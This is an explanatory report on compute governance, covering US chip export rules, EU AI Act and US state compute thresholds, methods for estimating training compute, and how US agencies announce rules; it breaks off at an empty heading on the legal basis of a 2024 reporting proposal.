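# Compute governance: how rules, guidance and enforcement tell AI developers and cloud providers what is expected of them

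## Background: computing power, the firms involved and the instruments regulators have

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through computing power, or compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI models and the work those chips do. For example, a government might require a company to report a very large training run, or refuse a licence for a shipment of chips. Most of the practice is recent. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and the European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models according to the compute used to train them.

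The companies concerned often struggle to tell how firm a constraint is. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licence requirements for advanced chips across most of the world. Later that year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule, so companies that had planned around it in early 2025 had prepared for a regime that never operated. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

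### Why regulators look at compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can share copies for almost nothing, and no authority can reliably recall them. A chip, by contrast, does one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, bases its case for compute governance on this contrast. Large computing sites are easy to detect, the holder of a chip can exclude others from using it, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and very few companies make them.

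Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, need a great many chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of roughly 40 to 90. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more and wiring more chips together. They did so because the returns were dependable. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", which show that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, although performance on any particular task is much harder to predict.

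Installations of this size are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a site with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Chips were also scarce then, and companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

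Another reason for regulators to watch training in particular is that they may be unable to control a model if they wait until it is deployed. Running one copy of a finished model takes comparatively little hardware, and copies can spread anywhere if the model is stolen or openly released.

Sastry and colleagues set out many of the limits to this case. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a specialised model can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. A satellite image may show a data centre but not what runs inside it. Critics also argue that licensing large amounts of compute would protect incumbents, and that export controls give China a stronger motive to build its own chip industry. These objections weigh more heavily against using compute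 to measure danger than against using it to find the handful of companies a regulator needs to talk to, for which a rough proxy is usually enough.

### From chip designer to developer

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Nvidia designs most of them, and held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had roughly 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. A packaging and testing company, which export lawyers call an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), then finishes the chip. These market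 shares are several years old, but they explain why regulators saw an opportunity in the chip supply chain.

An exporter ships the chips, usually inside servers, to a data centre. The data centre's operator may use them itself or rent them out. Three cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, dominate the rental market outside China. The chain ends with the developer, the company that trains the model. Google and Meta own their data centres, while most other developers rent.

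Regulators have imposed duties at nearly every link in the computing supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries and packaging companies. Export licence requirements apply to whoever ships the chips, and the interim final rule of November 2026 extends duties to foreign data centres that rent out the chips. The EU AI Act covers developers.

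A rule that covers one firm in the supply chain often leaves another firm's activities uncovered. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The exporter sold chips to a Malaysian data centre, which then sold a service, so no restricted chip entered China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of importers.

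### Units: total work and available capacity

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Regulators measure the compute used in a training run by the total number of FLOP. FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed.

A cluster, in the definition of Sastry and colleagues, is any amount of compute that one can view as a single system, even if its parts sit in different places. To rate the capacity of chips, US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

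TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The number of steps is doubled because each one consists of a multiplication and an addition. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses a less precise format. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips.

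The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch calculation, equates that to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Each chip therefore has a TPP of around 16,000, or about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

Running without pause at peak speed, 750 such chips would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten times as many chips would need about fifteen days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of peak speed. A limit on capacity therefore slows a customer down but does not cap the total compute the customer can use over time. A threshold on total training compute does not count chips that stand idle or that run finished models for users. Amazon Web Services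 once estimated that running trained models, which engineers call inference, made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

### Supervising developers and controlling access to chips

Governments use compute as a regulatory tool for two purposes, which are often confused in public debate. One is to supervise what developers train, so that the makers of the most capable models assess risks and report incidents. Laws with this purpose apply according to how much compute went into a model. The other is to control who gets access to advanced chips, whatever they intend to do with them, and these laws restrict access based on who owns the customer.

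Part of the confusion between AI safety and export control goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which pursued both. It required developers to notify the government of frontier training runs and share the results of safety tests. It also called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who a foreign customer is. Researchers had proposed these checks to close a gap in the chip export controls. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

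The only federal rules that remain binding are those that control access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export rules, which can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Federal policy towards developers, by contrast, is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The criterion for which models the order covers is performance on a classified test of cyber capabilities, not compute. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section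 authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

No binding federal compute threshold applies to an American company that trains a very large model in an American data centre. Its duties as a developer come from EU law, if it offers the model in the EU, and from the laws on frontier developers that several US states have passed.

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The legal news site Mondaq explains that existing statutes and regulations keep the old term, so readers will find both in US documents.

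### The instruments in order of legal force

A constraint usually reaches companies through a series of documents that differ greatly in what they require. The table lists them from least to most binding.

| Instrument | What it means for a company | How it can fall away |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the Unified Agenda, the list of rules that US federal agencies are preparing | No duty; an early sign of intent | The agency delays or drops the plan |
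| Proposed rule | No duty yet; a draft open for comment | The agency withdraws or rewrites it |
| Guidance | No new duty; the agency's reading of duties already in force | The agency changes its reading |
| Interim final or final rule | A duty from the effective date | The agency rescinds it or a court strikes it down |
| Statute | A duty, or the power from which an agency makes rules | The legislature amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
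| Enforcement action | A demand, order or penalty against a particular company | The company wins a challenge or settles |

Guidance carries more weight than a proposed rule because it concerns law that already applies, so a company that ignores it risks a penalty now rather than just being unprepared if the rule takes effect. But guidance gives companies little protection if the rules change. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and cloud companies relied on that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice.

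Despite its name, an interim final rule is binding before the agency has dealt with public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), for example, took effect on 17 November 2023, while the comment period ran until 18 December. Executive orders do not fit neatly into the table because they mainly instruct agencies. They usually affect companies later, through the rules or programmes that agencies base on them.

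### Five questions for any signal

A company that judged the AI Diffusion Rule by its legal rank alone would have misjudged it. A company can judge a regulatory signal better by asking whom it binds and from when, whether anyone can measure the conduct it covers, who enforces it and with what staff and penalties, and whether it would survive a lawsuit or a change of government.

A duty placed on one party often affects another. Under the November 2026 rule, the exporter and the data centre need the licence, but a developer that rents capacity will be affected when its provider starts asking about its shareholders.

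The date on which a duty begins also needs checking. That rule takes effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November 2026, but The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule covered rented computing all along, which would make some earlier contracts violations.

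Officials can count chips at the point of sale, but Ansari points out that export controls do not by themselves show where the chips go afterwards or who uses them. Laws on training depend on figures that developers report about themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking those figures.

Penalties matter only if an authority learns of a breach and has the staff to pursue it. BIS enforces the export rules. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers over them began in August 2026. A company may worry less about a large maximum fine from an office with few investigators than about a smaller fine from an agency that inspects regularly.

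Durability is the hardest of the five to judge. An executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to, as Executive Order 14110 showed. A rule is harder to undo but cannot go beyond the authority granted by statute. WilmerHale sees room for doubt about whether the November 2026 rule stays within that authority, because BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. The state laws are statutes, so they do not depend on an agency's position, but they face pressure from Washington. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of December 2025 targets the burden of differing state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and Mondaq suggests that the legislative proposals the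 White House is preparing could include such a step.

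## Setting compute thresholds and the duties that follow for developers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators adopted these thresholds because they had to decide which developers owe safety duties before anyone could test the models. A developer cannot know in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, but it knows roughly how much compute training will use because it has to reserve chips well ahead of time.

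The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which a small company may find hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this threshold on a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It estimated the training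 compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission raised it tenfold after consultation. It did so because the smallest models in its original sample came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The test also has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be.

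The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, which dates from 2023, is meant to identify the most advanced models. The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regular reporting duty at the same level in 2024, but the figure now appears only in state law.

A model can fall between the European and American thresholds. Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article, reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the Californian one.

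### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips they used. The estimate from design is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model first makes a prediction, using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then uses about four more to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change.

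Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. It also gives a more general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a mixture of experts, this method counts only the active parameters. If the model in the example had 5 trillion parameters in total, using that total in the formula would overstate the model's compute tenfold.

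The estimate from hardware is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. For one of its sample models, the Commission calculated about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%.

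Training the 9 × 10^25-operation model would take about 25,000 H100 chips running for 105 days at 40% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the same chips would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Misjudging utilisation by ten percentage points could therefore put the run on the wrong side of the American threshold. The first formula is usually more reliable for developers, who know their own parameter and token counts, but an outsider who can see only the chips has to use the second.

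The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute, provided that the developer's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. For an estimate of 9 × 10^25, a 30% margin runs from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU threshold, so the margin makes no difference there. California's statute has no comparable margin, so a developer with this estimate would be unwise to assume that the law doesn't apply to it.

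The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, whereas the total processing performance (TPP) measure in US export rules gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers and estimates its compute from hardware usage must use the chip's 8-bit peak speed, which on an H100 is about twice the 16-bit speed.

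### What counts towards the total

Training rarely ends with pre-training, the first long run on a large body of data. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. If this adds 15% to the compute, the total becomes 1.035 × 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so the developer crossed the state's threshold after pre-training finished. The extra 15% doesn't change this model's status in the EU, but it would for a model with a tenth of the parameters. With 50 billion active parameters and the same data, that model would finish pre-training at 9 × 10^24 and then pass the EU's threshold of 10^25.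 Such cases are likely to become more common. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the stage after pre-training as increasingly important and expensive since late 2024.

The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. It also includes compute used to generate data that is later discarded, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

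Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can add a lot to a model's total. Suppose our developer wants 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text and keeps one in ten of the tokens generated. A model with 500 billion active parameters would have to generate 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. That is slightly more than the 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP that reinforcement learning added in the example. California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so the same model can have different totals under the EU and California rules.

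When developers count training compute, they can leave out compute used only to test a model, such as for safety evaluations, and compute used for experiments that informed their engineers but didn't directly contribute to the model. They can also leave out compute used to train reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. If a developer builds a model from existing weights (a trained model's parameter values), it must include the compute used to produce those weights.

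Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, gets more lenient treatment because the developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, even if it owns that model. However, the rule on synthetic data still appears to apply. For example, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. If a model with 500 billion active parameters wrote all of those tokens and the developer kept them private, generating them would add another 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the threshold.

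The compute count also continues after release. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider does to the model afterwards as work on the same model. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 therefore has to keep tracking the model's total compute.

When another company modifies a model, the Commission generally considers that company the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for its compute figure, because without it the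 limit in this example would be nine times lower. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach these levels today.

California's SB 53 avoids the problem differently, by defining a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer by doing so.

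### What developers must do above each threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

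A developer outside the EU has the same duties if it places its model on the EU market, even indirectly. If a European company builds the model into a product sold in the EU, the European Commission regards the original developer as the provider, unless that developer had clearly excluded use in the EU.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, and Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers. The table compares the EU rules on systemic risk with the Californian and New York statutes.

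| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | All frontier developers: publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones: also publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement with the state |
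| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The revenue tests spare start-ups and academic groups the heavier duties. They also allow a well-funded company with few customers to train a very large model with far fewer duties than an established rival. In California, such a company still has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a young company has the full set of duties as soon as its model qualifies.

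Penalties differ far more than the duties. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A Californian penalty of $1 million would be negligible for such a company, unless the state found many separate violations. The state laws probably put more pressure on large developers by making them publish safety frameworks than by fining them, because journalists, employees and courts can hold a company to what it has published.

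According to Mondaq, providers in the EU have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Newer models have no grace period. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

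A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold, because the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have allocated the compute by then. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore becomes subject to the notification duty before the run starts.

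The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and can fine the provider for not notifying it.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model, usually because it lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider has to prove this and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of data and the tools the model will use. Pointing to safeguards does not help at this stage, because the Commission considers that a dangerous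 model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing.

The duties continue to apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A developer would take a considerable risk by delaying its safety work in the hope of a favourable decision.

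High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models, and the Commission reads the definition that way. As the best models improve, a model just above 10^25 falls further behind them, so its provider has a better case for removal. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The procedure could therefore partly make up for the threshold becoming outdated, although each provider would have to make its own case.

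The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The panel's members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

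### Who can change the thresholds

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to approve. It can also add benchmarks or other indicators. The 10^23 figure is even easier to change because it appears only in guidelines, which do not bind providers and can be amended by the Commission at any time.

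California and New York set the 10^26 threshold in statute, so only their legislatures can change it. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, starting by 1 January 2027.

The Commission has considered a revision for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had given lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk.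 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

No new figure appears to have followed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force. Mayer Brown (2026) says the guidelines on general-purpose AI were published on 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date is probably an error rather than a sign of a new edition.

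Waiting for the threshold to rise would be risky for a developer that plans a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP. The duty to notify the Commission starts when the developer plans the training run, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

### Whether training compute is the right test

Critics of compute thresholds make two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that a fixed threshold covers too many models, because developers use more compute for training every year and models that no longer stand out still exceed it. France and Germany base their position on this complaint, which raising the threshold would address. The second is that the threshold misses dangerous models, because developers can achieve the same capability with less training compute, and a higher threshold would miss more of them.

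Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. Because algorithms keep improving, a legislator who sets a threshold is also predicting how efficient future training will be.

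Ansari also reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model use more compute when it answers. The Commission's counting rules partly address the first three, because a provider must include the compute used to produce any weights it builds on, but they don't address the fourth.

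Inference compute is the hardest problem for training thresholds. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or produce many answers and select the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used enough inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but real cases point in the same direction. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

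The first formula can be used to estimate roughly how much compute went into training that model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which V3.2 descends, lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. This comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek's later training added to that total, and so would any unpublished synthetic data, so V3.2 may be closer to 10^25 than the estimate suggests. Even so, a model near or below the threshold competed with one of the strongest models of its time on some tasks.

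Tools and data can raise capability further without any change to the model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Gains of that size probably occur only in narrow fields, but these may include the ones that worry regulators, such as cyberattack or weapons design.

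The main defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to identify which models deserve a closer look, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They point out that compute is closely related to capability, that developers can calculate it before training, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. Capability tests are expensive and come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as an initial filter, then using capability tests and other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs.

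None of the three laws follows this design completely. In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 is immediately subject to the full duties, including testing. The provider can then use test results to argue for removal, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either procedure, so it covers a weak model above 10^26 but not a dangerous one below it. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 selects models by a cyber capability test instead of compute, but participation is voluntary.

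The 2026 papers do not call for abolishing thresholds. Goemans and colleagues want regulators to add duties covering the systems built around models, the companies that run them and cloud providers. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how regulators treat frontier developers. But the proposals would extend oversight well beyond the model, so the paper does not read as a plea for lighter rules. The state revenue tests already move a little in this direction by making the heavier duties depend on the company as well as the model.

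Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful preliminary screen and also reviews twenty ways to govern inference. Fifteen of them rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None was rated adequate against a state that runs a model itself and has the resources to evade the controls. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, as a second person checked only seven. Compute is therefore the most practical starting point for a regulator that wants to act now, provided it can also regulate models that fall below the threshold. The EU has given itself that power, so developers whose models fall below its lower threshold can't be sure they are exempt.

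Outsiders can't easily judge how well the thresholds work for the newest models. Digital Magazin notes that developers of proprietary models have not officially published their compute figures, so the public has only estimates. For the closed frontier models of 2026, even estimates appear to be missing. The Commission should receive figures through notifications, but researchers and competitors cannot use those to check which models are above 10^25 or 10^26, or how closely capability still follows compute.

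## Announcing a rule: agendas, proposals and withdrawn drafts

The EU and US states set their main thresholds by statute, so developers could follow the drafts for months before they became law. US federal rules on compute come mostly from BIS, and the notice developers get varies much more. BIS proposed two rules in 2024 that seem never to have become final, and in May 2025 it abandoned a third rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It released the text of the November 2026 rule only three days before it took effect.

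### How a rule becomes visible

A planned rule usually appears first in the Unified Agenda. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to publish an agenda twice a year, covering rules that may have a significant economic impact on many small businesses and other small entities. The spring 2025 edition covered 69 agencies, according to its introduction in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. An entry gives the rule's title, a short description, its current stage and a target date for the next step, but not the text of the rule.

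Each entry also has a regulation identifier number, or RIN, which normally stays with the rule through every later stage. BIS's numbers begin with 0694. Agencies sometimes change a rule's title, and BIS often prepares several chip rules at once, so the RIN helps readers track a particular rule.

The agenda itself can be late. A proposed rule that another department published on 11 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) refers to the fall 2024 edition as the latest one available when officials drafted the rule. The government had withdrawn that edition from the Federal Register, although it stayed on a White House website. The introduction to the spring 2025 edition appeared in print on 22 September, after several of BIS's target dates, in July and August, had already passed.

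Agencies send drafts of significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews them and gathers comments from other departments. OIRA's website shows each draft's title, the date it arrived and its stage, such as proposed rule or final rule. Companies cannot read the draft there, but they learn that the agency has written one.

When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes the full text, with definitions, deadlines and its estimate of the costs. It invites comments and often lists the points on which it most wants advice, so companies can see which parts may still change. The agency then revises the text, sends it back to OIRA if the rule is significant, and publishes a final rule with an effective date.

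BIS can issue a rule without proposing it first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the general requirement to consult the public beforehand. It often issues an interim final rule and takes comments afterwards. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of it.

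The November 2026 rule gave even less time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and that the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and certain shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. BIS can also go straight to a final rule. In January 2026 it eased its licence reviews for certain chip exports to China in a final rule that took effect on the day of publication.

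### The 2024 proposal on reports from developers

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed that the largest AI developers and owners of computing clusters report to it every quarter. Under the proposal, number 0694-AJ55 in the Federal Register (2024), the trigger was either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

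The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. BIS did not specify which format to use, but it did exclude "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros.

The two triggers fit together. A cluster at the threshold, running at its peak, would take

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about 12 days, to complete a reportable training run. At 40% utilisation it would take about 29 days. A developer could also pass 10^26 on a smaller cluster by training for longer, and the first trigger would have caught that case.

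BIS wanted developers to report plans as well as completed work. Notifications would have been due in mid-January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. A developer that planned to start a large run in September would have had to report it by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

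A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The duty would have covered US companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a very small burden compared with the cost of a training run of this size.

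The questions would not have been new to some developers, because BIS had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The proposal showed them that the government intended to keep collecting this information.

#### The legal basis and what became of it

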